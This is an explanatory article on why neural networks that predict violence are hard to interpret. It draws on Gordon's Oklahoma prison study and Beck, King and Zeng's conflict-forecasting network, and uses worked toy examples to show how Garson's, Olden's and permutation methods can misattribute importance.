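# Why neural networks that predict violence are hard to interpret, and what interpretability methods can recover

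## How a neural network turns a case record into a violence score

A neural network is a mathematical model that turns a list of numbers into one or more output numbers through layers of simple calculations. In violence prediction, the list describes a person or a place, using information such as age, past arrests, the words in a nurse's notes or recent battle deaths. The output is a score for the chance of violence, such as a new violent offence, an assault on a hospital ward or an outbreak of armed conflict. Researchers have built statistical scores for reoffending since the 1920s, and the early ones were simple sums of points. Neural networks entered the field in the early 1990s. Gordon knew of no earlier psychological study that had used one to predict an individual's behaviour when writing *A Neural Network Approach to the Prediction of Violence* (1992), a doctoral dissertation at Oklahoma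 State University.

Anyone with access to such a network can see the numbers that go in and the score that comes out. The network calculates the score using weights, which are numbers that set how strongly one part of the network feeds into another. It is hard to say why a particular person's score is high because a computer finds the weights by trial and error, so no programmer has a reason on record for choosing them.

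### From a prison file to a score

Gordon worked from the records of 392 men who had entered Oklahoma prisons, and trained networks to identify those whose current offence was violent. Gordon first converted each file into numbers. A numerical variable, such as an intelligence score or a count of violent arrests, takes one input, while a categorical variable takes several. Marital status, for example, can use separate inputs for single, married and divorced, each set to 1 or 0, with all three set to 0 if the man's status is unknown. This encoding turned 48 variables into 60 inputs. Where a file lacked a measurement such as an intelligence score, Gordon filled in the sample average.

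A hidden unit is a small calculation between the inputs and the output. Each one multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a nonlinear function, meaning one whose graph is not a straight line. Gordon's networks used an S-shaped curve that converts any total into a number between 0 and 1. The output units then do the same with the values of the hidden units. Many networks first produce a value called the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative, and then convert it into a probability.

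The hidden units make the model hard to interpret. Sheu (2020), in *Illuminating the Black Box*, a guide to neural networks for psychiatrists, points out that a network with one output and no hidden units is logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Each input then has a single weight, and if that weight is positive, increasing the input always raises the score. With a hidden layer, the score depends on the hidden units, which each depend on the inputs, so an input can raise the score through one hidden unit and lower it through another.

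Training sets the weights. In Gordon's account they start as random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1, so the first scores are meaningless. The program takes one case, calculates the output, compares it with the correct answer and works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error. It then changes each weight slightly to reduce the error on that case, and goes on to the next. It may run through all the cases thousands of times before it fixes the weights. The procedure doesn't require a hidden unit to stand for anything a psychologist or judge would recognise.

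### A network small enough to work by hand

The following network has three yes/no inputs, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. The weights are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

- x1: the person has a previous arrest for violence
- x2: the person is under 25
- x3: the person is on probation

The network has three hidden units. Each applies a nonlinear function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. ReLU is common in modern networks.

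- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- h2 = ReLU(3·x3)
- h3 = ReLU(3·x3)

The logit is 4·h1 + h2 − h3 − 3, and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)).

For a man of 22 who has a previous violent arrest and is on probation, all three inputs are 1. Then h1 = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, and h2 and h3 are both 3. The logit is 4 + 3 − 3 − 3 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73. A man of 40 with the same arrest and probation order has an age input of 0, so h1 = ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0. His logit is 0 + 3 − 3 − 3 = −3, which gives a probability of 0.05. Three yes/no inputs have only eight possible combinations, so a table can list the network's output for every one.

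| Previous violent arrest (x1) | Under 25 (x2) | On probation (x3) | h1 | h2 | h3 | Logit | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 0.05 |
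| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.73 |

A previous arrest raises the score of a man under 25 from 0.05 to 0.73 but does not change the score of a man over 25. This is called an interaction, because the effect of one input depends on the value of another, so no single number describes how much a previous arrest counts. Logistic regression on the same three inputs could not reproduce the table unless the analyst added a term for "arrest and under 25 together". Gordon saw this as a reason to try neural networks in criminology, where researchers don't know in advance which interactions to look for and ten variables already allow 1,023 combinations.

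Probation (x3) never affects the score, because it switches on two hidden units whose effects cancel when the output adds one and subtracts the other. Yet the connections from x3 have the largest weights in the first layer, so measuring an input's importance by the size of its weights can be misleading.

We can use the same network to illustrate one step of training. Suppose a man of 22 with a previous violent arrest, not on probation, committed a violent offence. The correct answer is 1 and the network gave 0.73, so the error is 0.27. Under a common training rule with a step size of 0.1, the weight on h1 grows by 0.1 × 0.27 × 1, from 4 to 4.027, and the constant moves from −3 to −2.973. These two changes raise the man's score to 0.74. A real training step would also adjust the weights that lead into h1. Each case changes the weights slightly in this way, and the changes add up to produce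 the final weights.

### Why a real network cannot be read this way

Sixty yes/no inputs would need a table of 2^60 rows, which is more than a billion billion. Reading the weights instead does not help much. Gordon's best network on the full set of inputs had 60 inputs, 25 hidden units and two output units. It therefore had 1,500 weights into the hidden layer, 50 out of it and 27 constants, for a total of 1,577 numbers, fitted to 261 men at a time. Every hidden unit adds up all 60 inputs, so no unit has an obvious name. The cancellation between h2 and h3 is easy to see with three units and round-number weights. Among 25 units, a cancellation could involve six units, be only approximate, and occur for some men but not others.

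The data also did not determine a single set of weights. Gordon tried 15 sizes of hidden layer on the 60 inputs, from 5 units to 200, and found rather small differences in accuracy. On average the networks classified 71 per cent of new cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 4 points. By the same count as before, the smallest of these networks has 317 adjustable numbers and the largest 12,602. If networks of such different sizes are about equally accurate, the weights in any one of them depend partly on arbitrary choices in how someone set it up.

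Modern networks are far larger. According to Sheu, a layer usually has between hundreds and tens of thousands of units, and two neighbouring layers of 1,000 units have a million weights between them.

This opacity comes from complexity, but people often confuse it with secrecy. *How the machine thinks*, an article on spam filters, credit scoring and similar systems, separates three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or a state, the public's lack of technical training, and opacity that comes from machine learning itself and the scale at which it works. The term "black box" covers both secret models and models too complex to follow. A court order can end secrecy, and if the hidden model only added up five point values, publishing them would explain its scores. Publishing Gordon's 1,577 numbers would let anyone recalculate a man's score, but not understand why it was high. Simpler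 kinds of model can also become too complex to follow. Sheu doubts that a linear regression with thousands of terms and many interactions deserves to be called interpretable, even though each coefficient keeps its textbook meaning.

### Three questions that "why" can mean

Someone who asks why a man received a high violence score may be asking what the score depends on, how the network computes it, or what causes the violence. The example network shows how much the answers to these questions differ.

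One can find out what the score depends on by changing an input and watching the score, without looking inside the network. Here the score depends on whether the person is both young and previously arrested, and not on probation.

The hidden units determine how the network computes the score. If h2 and h3 are deleted, the logit becomes 4·h1 − 3, and all eight rows of the table keep their scores even though the computation is different. So knowing exactly how the score depends on the case record isn't enough to tell which of the two networks produced it. Someone who knew only part of the computation, that h2 responds to probation and feeds the output, might wrongly conclude that probation affects the score.

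The causes of violence are facts about people, and the network may not represent them. Deleting the arrest from a 22-year-old's file lowers his score from 0.73 to 0.05 but does not change how dangerous he is. The arrest may stand in for something else, such as a habit of fighting or a heavily policed neighbourhood. Probation could affect violence even though it has no effect on the score. Supervision might prevent some violence while judges impose it mostly on men at higher risk, and if these effects cancel out in the records, an accurate network would ignore probation. Knowing what caused an assault does not explain how the network produced the score either. A quarrel the night before may fully explain the assault without being among the network's inputs.

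In *Machine learning for violence prediction*, a systematic review from the University of Oxford, Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025) likewise write that explanation methods in general do not establish a causal link between a variable and the outcome. In the journal version of July 2026, they add that a model meant to capture causes would need experiments or studies that come close to them, whereas most models rest on observational records. They also note that some decisions don't require knowing the causes. A service that only needs to decide whom to assess first can use an accurate score without knowing what causes the violence, but a clinician who wants to lower the risk needs to know the causes.

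### Whether the score is worth explaining

An explanation is only as good as the score it explains, so it helps to know how researchers judge scores. Suppose the example network scores 1,000 released prisoners. It gives 0.73 to the 200 who are under 25 and have a previous violent arrest, and 0.05 to the other 800. Over the next two years, 146 of the 200 and 38 of the 800 commit a violent offence.

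The base rate is the share of cases in which violence occurs, here 184 in 1,000, or 18.4 per cent. Counting correct predictions can therefore be misleading, because a model that predicted no violence in every case would be right about 82 per cent of the time.

The AUC (area under the curve) avoids that problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen violent case scores higher than a randomly chosen nonviolent one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In this invented population the AUC is 0.86.

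Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. The network's calibration is very good. It predicted a 73 per cent probability of violence for the first group, and 73 per cent of them were violent. It predicted 5 per cent for the second group, and 4.75 per cent were violent.

External validation means testing the model on people or places that played no part in building it. Suppose the network is used, unchanged, in a city where violence is half as common in both groups, at 73 of 200 in one and 19 of 800 in the other. The AUC falls only to 0.83, but the network still assigns 73 per cent to men of whom 36.5 per cent become violent. An explanation could describe perfectly how the network calculated that 73 per cent, even though the figure is twice the actual rate.

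*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two British models of heart-disease risk, neither of them a neural network, which other researchers had tested on two million patients. Their AUCs were almost the same, 0.771 for the first and 0.776 for the second. Despite its slightly higher AUC, the second model was the worse guide to treatment because it overestimated risk. At a threshold of 20 per cent risk, it picked out 206 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while the first picked out 110.

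This is especially a problem for violence because its base rate depends heavily on which outcome a study counts. In the older studies that Gordon gathered, the rate ranged from 0.3 per cent for return to prison over a violent parole violation to 52.6 per cent for rearrest on any charge. Where the rate was 0.3 per cent, the prediction models raised 19 false alarms for every correct alarm.

### What researchers have built

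Kozhevnikova and colleagues searched for every complex machine-learning model that predicted violence by an individual. They left out studies of reoffending in general and studies that used only brain scans or genes. They found 38 studies with 40 models, covering about 2.4 million people, 88 per cent of them male. Nine of the models were neural networks, and the review appears to have counted a tenth, built on Google's language model BERT, separately. The most common type was the random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

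The abstract of the 2025 review gives AUCs from 0.68 to 0.99, but its table includes a model at 0.63. The journal version changed the abstract's range to 0.50 to 0.98, while its table still runs from 0.63 to 0.99. All of these ranges make the field look better than it is, because when a study compared several models, the reviewers kept only the best one. AUC also doesn't measure calibration, which only eight studies reported.

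Only three studies included an external validation, and all three found lower accuracy. None of their models was a neural network. The largest drop was for a gradient-boosting model, another method based on decision trees, that predicted violent reoffending within six months. Its AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.69 when the researchers tested it in another place. The reviewers judged 31 of the 38 studies to be at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in design or analysis could have distorted the results, and they recommended none of the models for use. In six studies, the inputs may have included part of the definition of the outcome. If so, an explanation of the model could correctly identify its most important input without revealing anything about violence.

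Neural networks do not clearly predict violence better than simpler models. *Predicting criminal and violent outcomes in psychiatry* (Watts, de Azevedo Cardoso and colleagues, 2022) lists two studies that compared a network with a regression model on the same data, and the regression model did better in both. Among 404 Swedish offenders with mental disorders, the network's AUC ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 and that of logistic regression from 0.66 to 0.77. On nearly 30,000 records from a psychiatric hospital in Texas, the network reached 0.71 and a regression-type model 0.78. A third study in the list used doctors' and nurses' notes from Dutch psychiatric wards to compare several kinds of network with simpler models. A network had the highest AUC, 0.788, but the same type of network also had the lowest, 0.654, when the researchers converted the text into numbers differently.

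### Faithful explanations of noise

The most common flaw the reviewers found was in the analysis, and much of it was overfitting. A model overfits when it captures chance features of its training cases as well as patterns that will recur. The risk is greater when the model is more complex or there are fewer cases. As a rule of thumb, a complex model needs at least 20 violent outcomes per input variable. The review reports this ratio for five of the neural networks, and it ranges from 6.3 to 17.1.

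A network can learn patterns that arose by chance. Suppose a fifth of the men in a sample are violent, and violence is unrelated to their recorded traits. Suppose also that 1,000 combinations of traits, such as "under 25, divorced and on probation", each fit three men. The chance that all three are violent is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008, so about eight of the combinations will look like perfect predictors of violence. A network with enough hidden units can learn all eight, which raises its accuracy on the training cases but lowers it on new ones.

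Gordon describes a 1988 statistical model, again not a neural network, that used 64 predictors and classified 93 per cent of mental patients correctly. The researchers never tested it on a second sample, and Gordon called the results "somewhat meaningless".

An explanation of a score is faithful if it correctly describes what the model did. For the overfitted network, a faithful explanation would report that this man's score is high because he is under 25, divorced and on probation. A clinician might well find that plausible, but the network learned the pattern from three men who happened to be in the training sample. Checking the explanation against the network would reveal no mistake, and only new cases would show that the pattern does not hold outside the sample.

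Overfitting is likely to distort explanations most for the highest scores, which are the ones people most want explained. According to Van Calster and colleagues, overfitted models predict too high a risk for high-risk people and too low a risk for low-risk people. Part of a man's high score may therefore come from noise, and a faithful explanation of the score will include that noise as a reason.

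## Reading the weights of a network trained on Oklahoma prison records

Gordon wanted to know whether a neural network could identify the violent men among the 392 prisoners she studied better than a linear method, and whether the trained weights would show how much each variable contributed. Her accuracy results come first because they bear on whether the weights are worth reading.

### Violent men and other prisoners

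Gordon drew the men from a random sample of prisoners who entered the Oklahoma system in 1983. She counted a man as violent if he was in prison for homicide, kidnapping, sexual assault, robbery, aggravated assault or arson that endangered life. By this definition, 105 of the 392 men (27 per cent) were violent. All these offences had already happened, and she wrote that her models "postdict" violence. The network learned to separate men imprisoned for violence from men imprisoned for other offences, using data that didn't cover what anyone did after release.

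Prison staff assessed the men on average 175 days after their arrest, so the personality scores may partly reflect the arrest and its aftermath. The comparison with other prisoners also affects what the inputs mean. In this sample, men who were on probation when they offended were less likely to be in prison for violence. This may be because a minor offence can send a man on probation to prison when it would not have sent someone else there. A network could then use probation to classify these men correctly even if probation made nobody less violent.

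Missing information causes a further problem. Gordon could not establish whether 130 of the men had an irregular work history, and she replaced missing answers with the sample average. On a yes/no item, that average is a fraction, which no man with a known answer has, so a network can learn to recognise the men whose information is missing. The proportion of missing answers differed significantly between violent and nonviolent men on this item, child abuse and intelligence, so these inputs may carry information about record-keeping as well as about the men.

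### The network against a linear method

For comparison, Gordon used linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method that, like logistic regression, multiplies each input by one coefficient and adds up the products. She split the men into three groups, built each model on two groups and tested it on the third, and averaged the results over the three possible arrangements.

With all 60 inputs, the network classified every training case correctly and 75.6 per cent of the test cases. Discriminant analysis classified 73.0 per cent of the test cases correctly. Labelling every man nonviolent would have been correct 73 per cent of the time. The network classified about nine more of the 392 men correctly than that rule would have, and it missed 58 per cent of the violent men.

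Gordon then ran a stepwise discriminant analysis, which adds variables one at a time and keeps those that improve the fit enough. This left 17 inputs. The network reached 76.1 per cent with these inputs, and discriminant analysis reached 79.1 per cent, the only result in the study significantly better than calling everyone nonviolent.

All of these figures are probably too high, partly because Gordon chose the 17 inputs using all 392 men, including those on whom she later tested the models. Some inputs may have been chosen because of chance patterns among the test cases. She also used a linear method to choose them, which favoured discriminant analysis because it is also linear.

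The network's accuracy figures may be too high because Gordon used the test cases to choose the network. She saved each network nine or ten times during training and kept the version that did best on the test cases. She also chose the size of the hidden layer by accuracy on the first test group, where 25 units scored 79.4 per cent. The average over all three groups was 75.6 per cent, so accuracy on the other two must have been between 73 and 74 per cent, about the same as calling every man in those groups nonviolent. *Methodological issues in building, training, and testing artificial neural networks*, a guide for ecologists, warns that a model may generalise poorly if its developers did not keep the test data independent. It also recommends comparing every network with a linear model, which may do as well or better.

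### Accuracy at strict thresholds

Gordon nevertheless saw an advantage for the network when she demanded more certainty. Normally a model is counted as identifying a violent man if it rates violence as more likely than not. Gordon raised the score required in steps from 0.50 to 0.90. With 17 inputs, the share of violent men correctly classified fell from 54 to 41 per cent for the network and from 48 to 5 per cent for discriminant analysis. She called this strong support for neural networks when an agency wants high confidence.

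The result mostly reflects how she trained the networks. The 17-input versions came from a stage of training at which every output for a training case was within 0.05 or 0.10 of the correct 0 or 1. A network trained that way tends to give extreme scores to new men too, so a stricter threshold excludes few of them. Replacing every discriminant analysis score above 0.50 with 0.99 would give that method the same apparent advantage. It would then correctly classify 48 per cent of the violent men at the 0.90 threshold, more than the network did, although the new scores would contain no additional information.

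Her figures also leave out the false alarms at strict thresholds. At the ordinary threshold, the 17-input network classified about 46 nonviolent men as violent, and only 56 per cent of the men it classified as violent were. If the same share of false alarms as of correct classifications scored above 0.90, a man with a score that high would also have had a 56 per cent chance of being violent.

A preliminary experiment in Gordon's dissertation shows that a network can classify cases as violent even when its inputs have no relation to the labels it was trained on. Gordon generated 100 cases with three random inputs each and labelled 20 of them violent at random. On new random cases, the trained network classified an average of 15 per cent as violent, while discriminant analysis classified none that way. She took this as a sign that networks might cope better with rare outcomes. But because the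 labels were random, the network could only have learned accidental patterns in those 100 cases, and the new cases had no correct answers to check it against.

### Garson's formula

Researchers can try to read a network's weights even if it predicts poorly. In *An Empirical Measure of Element Contribution in Neural Networks*, Mak and Blanning (1998) argue that the weights provide plenty of information, but that it is hard to interpret. Gordon used a formula, published by G. D. Garson in the magazine *AI Expert* in 1991, that reduces all the weights to one number per input.

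The calculation has three steps and ignores plus and minus signs throughout.

1. For each hidden unit, divide the size of each incoming weight by the total size of all the weights coming into that unit. This gives each input a fraction of the unit.
2. Multiply each fraction by the size of the weight from that hidden unit to the output.
3. Add up each input's results over all the hidden units, and divide by the total for all inputs, so that the shares sum to 1.

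If w_ij is the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and v_j is the weight from hidden unit j to the output, then:

share of input i = Σ_j ( |w_ij| / Σ_k |w_kj| ) × |v_j| ÷ Σ_j |v_j|

This is a shorter way of writing the equation in *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, a study of plant material that used the method to explain its network. Other papers describe Garson's method differently. According to *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*, the original formula left out the weights between the hidden layer and the output, and a later modification added them. But Gordon, who cites the page of the 1991 article, includes those weights in her list of the formula's terms. *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* gives another formula,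 without a separate term for the output weights. Readers therefore need to check which calculation produced a given "Garson importance".

### What the ranking contained

To apply the formula, Gordon trained one more network on all 392 men and all 60 inputs. If every input had counted equally, each would have had a share of 1.7 per cent. The actual shares ranged from 4.4 per cent for a professional occupation to 0.9 per cent for the intelligence score. The next largest shares after professional occupation were for having escaped from custody, heroin use, living with a partner and being Native American.

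Professional occupation came top, which is odd because only about 1 per cent of the men, or roughly four, had one. The weights on a yes/no input affect a man's score only if the input is 1 for him, and training adjusts them only on such cases. The weights on this input could therefore become very large without affecting the other 388 or so men's scores, and a few men's records determined which input ranked as most "important".

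The bottom of the ranking is also odd, because the last 18 inputs were all personality scores, the intelligence score and two ages, with no yes/no inputs among them. An input's rank seems to have depended at least partly on how she coded it.

The stepwise analysis ranked the inputs differently. Its five strongest variables were probation, age, previous arrests for violence, a personality scale of social introversion, and being married. By weight, these ranked 6th, 47th, 22nd, 48th and 11th. Across the 17 variables that the stepwise analysis kept, the rank correlation between the two orders was 0.56, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. That figure leaves out the other 43 inputs, including the three with the largest shares. Seven inputs appeared in the top 17 of both rankings, only slightly more than the average of about five that two random lists of 17 from the 60 inputs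 would share.

Gordon expected some disagreement because the network could use nonlinear relationships and the stepwise analysis could not. If that were the explanation, the network should have predicted well from inputs chosen by weight. She tried the 53, 29 and 10 inputs with the largest shares. The network scored 72.0 per cent with 53 inputs and 74.3 per cent with 29, but failed to train with 10. Discriminant analysis scored between 74.0 and 74.3 per cent on the same three sets. All these scores were within little more than a percentage point of the score from calling every man nonviolent. She concluded that she had found no support for the idea that the weight analysis was useful.

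She applied the formula to only one network, so we cannot tell how much of the ranking would have stayed the same if she had retrained it from other random starting weights.

### From a large weight to a cause

The use of benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, ranked fairly high by both methods: 6th in the stepwise analysis and 15th by weight. Gordon warned against treating it as a predictor of violence. The information came from a medical interview after the arrest, and she suspected that doctors had prescribed the drugs to some men after they had committed a violent act. If so, the drug use was an effect of the violence. The agreement between the two methods does not rule this out, because both relied on the same records.

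The shares also don't indicate whether an input raises or lowers the score. R Documentation's *garson {NeuralNetTools}*, a help page for software that calculates them, describes them as absolute values. When Gordon described marriage and higher income as positive predictors of violence, she must have taken the direction from the linear analysis. Earlier research had linked both to less violence. She suggested that marriage might increase violence through the stress of providing for another person. Nothing in the weights supports this explanation over others, such as a difference in how often courts imprison married men for minor offences.

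### The formula on a network whose behaviour is known

Nobody knows the correct shares for the Oklahoma network, so we cannot use its ranking to check whether the formula works. The small invented network from the previous section is a better test because all eight of its possible scores are known. Its logit is 4·h1 + h2 − h3 − 3, and its score is high only if a man has a previous violent arrest (x1) and is under 25 (x2). Probation (x3) makes no difference.

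The hidden unit h1 has incoming weights of 1 from x1 and 1 from x2, so Garson's formula assigns half of h1 to each input. Multiplying by h1's output weight of 4 gives x1 and x2 a result of 2 each. Probation (x3) is the only input to h2 and h3, whose output weights are 1 and −1. The formula ignores signs, so x3 gets 1 from each unit, for a result of 2. The three results add up to 6, so each input gets a share of one third, even though only x1 and x2 affect the score.

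We can multiply the weights into h2 and h3 by 10, from 3 to 30, and divide their output weights by 10, to 0.1 and −0.1. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by 10 multiplies its value by 10, and the smaller output weight cancels the increase, so the network gives exactly the same scores. But x3 now gets 0.1 from each unit, or 0.2 out of a total of 4.2, so its share falls to about 5 per cent. Doing the reverse, with incoming weights of 0.3 and output weights of 10 and −10, raises its share to 83 per cent.

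The cause is the first step of the formula, which turns the incoming weights into fractions and so discards their overall size. Only the output weight then determines how much a hidden unit counts. But in a ReLU network, rescaling the weights can shift size from one layer to the other without changing the scores.

### Adding up signed products

Another method keeps the plus and minus signs of the weights. For each input, it multiplies the weight into each hidden unit by that unit's output weight, then adds up the products. The ecologist Julian Olden developed the method with a colleague, and RDocumentation, a reference site for the R programming language, describes a function named after him that does this calculation.

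In the example network, x1 gets a score of 1 × 4 = 4, and so does x2. Probation (x3) gets 3 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = 0, which correctly marks it as irrelevant. Making the weights larger in one layer and proportionally smaller in the other doesn't change these scores, because each product stays the same.

However, the sums of 4, 4 and 0 also fit a very different network, whose logit is 4·x1 + 4·x2 − 3. In that network, a man of 40 with a previous violent arrest would score 0.73, whereas in the example network he scores 0.05. The sums don't show that the arrest matters only for a man under 25 in the example network.

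Part of the reason is that neither method uses the constants. The constant of −1 in h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) keeps h1 at 0 unless both inputs are 1. If the constant were −2, h1 would always be 0 and every man would score 0.05. But the signed products would still be 4, 4 and 0, and Garson's shares would still be one third each.

The signed products of input and output weights can also sum to 0 for an input that affects the score. For example, a network might have two hidden units, ReLU(a) and ReLU(a − 3), where a is the number of previous arrests, with output weights of 1 and −1. The products are then 1 and −1, which sum to 0, even though each of the first three arrests adds 1 to the logit. Further arrests add nothing.

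### Why the weights are not unique

Many different sets of weights can produce the same scores, most simply because hidden units have no natural order. *Patch seriation to visualize data and model parameters* describes the order of the units in a network's layers as usually arbitrary. Gordon's best network on the full set of inputs had 25 hidden units, which can be arranged in more than 10^25 different orders, and moving a unit together with its weights changes no score. Reordering does not affect either formula, because both add up over all the hidden units. But a researcher who works out what the seventh unit does in one network cannot assume that the seventh unit in another does the same.

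The weights can also vary in a second way: a hidden unit's incoming weights can grow while its output weight shrinks, or the reverse. This leaves the scores exactly the same only for functions like ReLU. Gordon's hidden units use an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, so multiplying the incoming weights by 10 would change the scores, even if the output weights were divided by 10. But the curve is almost straight near the middle, so a unit that stays in that range can have smaller incoming weights and a larger output weight, with an adjustment to the output constant, and the scores will hardly change.

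Random starting weights can lead to larger differences, because training may arrive at another way of doing the same calculation. Suppose one training run ended with the example network and another ended with this one:

- h1 = ReLU(x1)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- logit = 4·h1 − 4·h2 − 3

Here a previous violent arrest adds 4 to the logit through h1. If the man is 25 or over, h2 subtracts that 4. If he is under 25, h2 is 0 and the 4 remains. This network gives the same score as the example network in all eight cases, so no test of accuracy could distinguish them. But the signed products for x1 are 4 and −4, which sum to 0. An analyst with only this network would conclude from that sum that previous violent arrests do not matter. If x1 and x2 were swapped, the scores would still be the same, but age would appear not to matter.

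The table shows what the two methods give for each version. Shares may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Version of the example network | Scores | Garson's shares for x1, x2, x3 (%) | Signed sums for x1, x2, x3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Original | 33, 33, 33 | 4, 4, 0 |
| Weights into h2 and h3 ten times larger, out of them ten times smaller | Same as original | 48, 48, 5 | 4, 4, 0 |
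| Rebuilt with two hidden units | Same as original | 75, 25, 0 | 0, 4, 0 |
| Constant in h1 changed to −2 | 0.05 for everyone | 33, 33, 33 | 4, 4, 0 |

Two sets of weights that give the same outputs also give the same errors, so the basic training rule favours neither, and the random starting weights can determine which set the network ends up with. An analyst could train many networks and average their shares, and would at least see how much the shares vary. But the average would describe the whole collection rather than the one network that produced the score that needs explaining.

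Separate training runs on real records usually produce networks that also differ in some of their scores, even if they are about equally accurate. A change in an input's share might then mean that the scores depend on different things, or only that the network computes the same scores in a different way. The weight formulas can't be used to determine which is the case.

### Tests on simulated data

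Researchers have tested both methods by training networks on invented data, in which they know how strongly each input affects the outcome, and checking whether the methods rank the inputs correctly. *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) found that signed products came closest. The similarity between the true and estimated rankings averaged 0.92 for signed products and ranged from 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's method did worst, although ecologists used it most.

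Fischer (2015) reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that most earlier comparisons had methodological flaws, and in his own simulations Garson's method did better than signed products on every sample.

The examples above help explain these conflicting results. The tests judge a method against relationships that researchers built into invented data, so its success depends on what those relationships are and how well the network learned them. Signed products work better when the relationships are nearly linear. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* explains that if the hidden units use linear functions, an analyst can read the contributions directly from the model's coefficients. In a network with one output, those coefficients are exactly the signed sums. But such a network is a linear model, with none of the interactions that led Gordon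 to try a neural network. The more a network relies on curves, thresholds and interactions, the more the sums can differ from the inputs' actual effects on its predictions.

*An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance* measures the importance of inputs without using the weights. It replaces the values of one input at a time with random ones and measures how much less accurate the network's predictions become. On simulated data with linear, nonlinear and overlapping relationships, this method ranked the inputs correctly every time and did at least as well as signed products. In the example network, randomising x3 changes no score. The first three networks in the table give identical scores, so the method gives identical results for all three, even though their weights differ.

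## Plotting what a war-forecasting network learned

Randomising an input shows how much a network relies on it, but not whether higher values raise or lower the network's score, or in which cases. A plot of the score against the input can show both. In *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict*, the political scientists Beck, King and Zeng (2000) drew such plots for a network that forecast armed disputes between states. They described its weights as "almost impossible to interpret directly" and examined its outputs instead.

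### Small effects for most pairs of states

In this field, a case is usually one pair of states in one year. By 2000, researchers had large datasets of these cases, but their findings about democracy, trade and other possible causes varied from article to article. Beck and colleagues knew of no statistical model of yearly data that had assigned a probability above 0.50 to a conflict that occurred.

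They conjectured that the causes of conflict have tiny effects for most pairs of states and large effects where war is already likely. Swaziland and St Lucia have almost no chance of going to war with each other, so if either became less democratic, nobody could detect the change in risk. But if Iran and Iraq became slightly more democratic, the risk of war between them might fall sharply.

Most statistical methods estimate something close to an average effect. Suppose democracy has no effect on 95 pairs of countries and lowers the risk of conflict for five others by 20 percentage points. The average effect is 1 point, which is wrong for all 100 pairs. A researcher who left out two of the five would estimate about 0.6 points, so small differences in the choice of cases could produce conflicting findings.

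Part of this pattern would appear even in logistic regression. Adding 1 to the logit raises a 1 per cent risk to 2.7 per cent and a 50 per cent risk to 73 per cent. The second change is larger only because of the way logits convert to probabilities. But Beck and colleagues thought the coefficients themselves also vary from pair to pair, depending on complicated combinations of all the inputs.

### How a network can represent varying effects

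The network of Beck and colleagues has 25 hidden units with S-shaped curves, as does Gordon's best network on the full set of inputs. With seven inputs, Beck and colleagues' network has 226 adjustable numbers, compared with eight for logistic regression.

A little calculus shows why effects can vary more in the network. If p is the predicted probability, a small increase in input i changes p at this rate:

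- logistic regression: p(1 − p) × b_i
- network: p(1 − p) × Σ_j v_j × w_ij × s_j(1 − s_j)

Here b_i is the regression coefficient, w_ij is the weight from input i to hidden unit j, v_j is the weight from that unit to the output, and s_j is the unit's value. The factor s_j(1 − s_j) is the steepness of the unit's curve, which is 0.25 when s_j is 0.5 and about 0.01 when s_j is 0.99. All seven inputs determine where a pair of states lies on each curve, so the same input can have 25 times as much effect through the same unit for one pair as for another. The signed products from the previous section leave out the steepness factor, so that method misses interactions.

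Beck and colleagues also tried a compromise between the two, a generalised additive model, which fits a separate curve for each input but leaves out most interactions. It identified 5.6 per cent of the disputes in the training data, compared with 25.3 per cent for the network.

### The forecasts for 1986 to 1989

The data covered 23,529 pair-years (one pair of states in one year) between 1947 and 1989, for pairs that were neighbours or included a major power. A militarised dispute began in 976 of them, or 4.1 per cent. Such disputes include threats and displays of force as well as wars. The inputs were whether the two states were neighbours, whether they were allies, how similar their alliances were, how unequal their military power was, a democracy score for each state, and the number of years since their last dispute.

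Beck and colleagues trained the network on data from the years up to 1985. They tried between 5 and 50 hidden units and chose 25 by testing on parts of that data. The training method favoured small weights to limit overfitting. They looked at the data from 1986 to 1989 only after choosing the network, a safeguard that Gordon's prison study lacked.

They counted a model as forecasting conflict when it gave a probability of at least 0.50. The counts below are converted from their percentages for the four test years.

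| | Logistic regression | Network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disputes correctly forecast (of 84) | 0 | 14 |
| False alarms (in 2,398 peaceful pair-years) | 0 | 14 |
| Correct forecasts in total (of 2,482) | 2,398 | 2,398 |

The two models were right equally often, because the network's 14 correct alarms offset its 14 false ones. But half of the network's alarms were correct, while only 3.4 per cent of all pair-years had a new dispute, so the network had picked out a small group of pairs at far higher risk than the rest.

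The network did better on the years it was trained on, where about 73 per cent of its alarms were right. In the test years it also overestimated the risk for the pairs it scored highest, which is a common sign of overfitting. Beck and colleagues thought either slight overfitting or a change in the world after 1985 could explain the drop.

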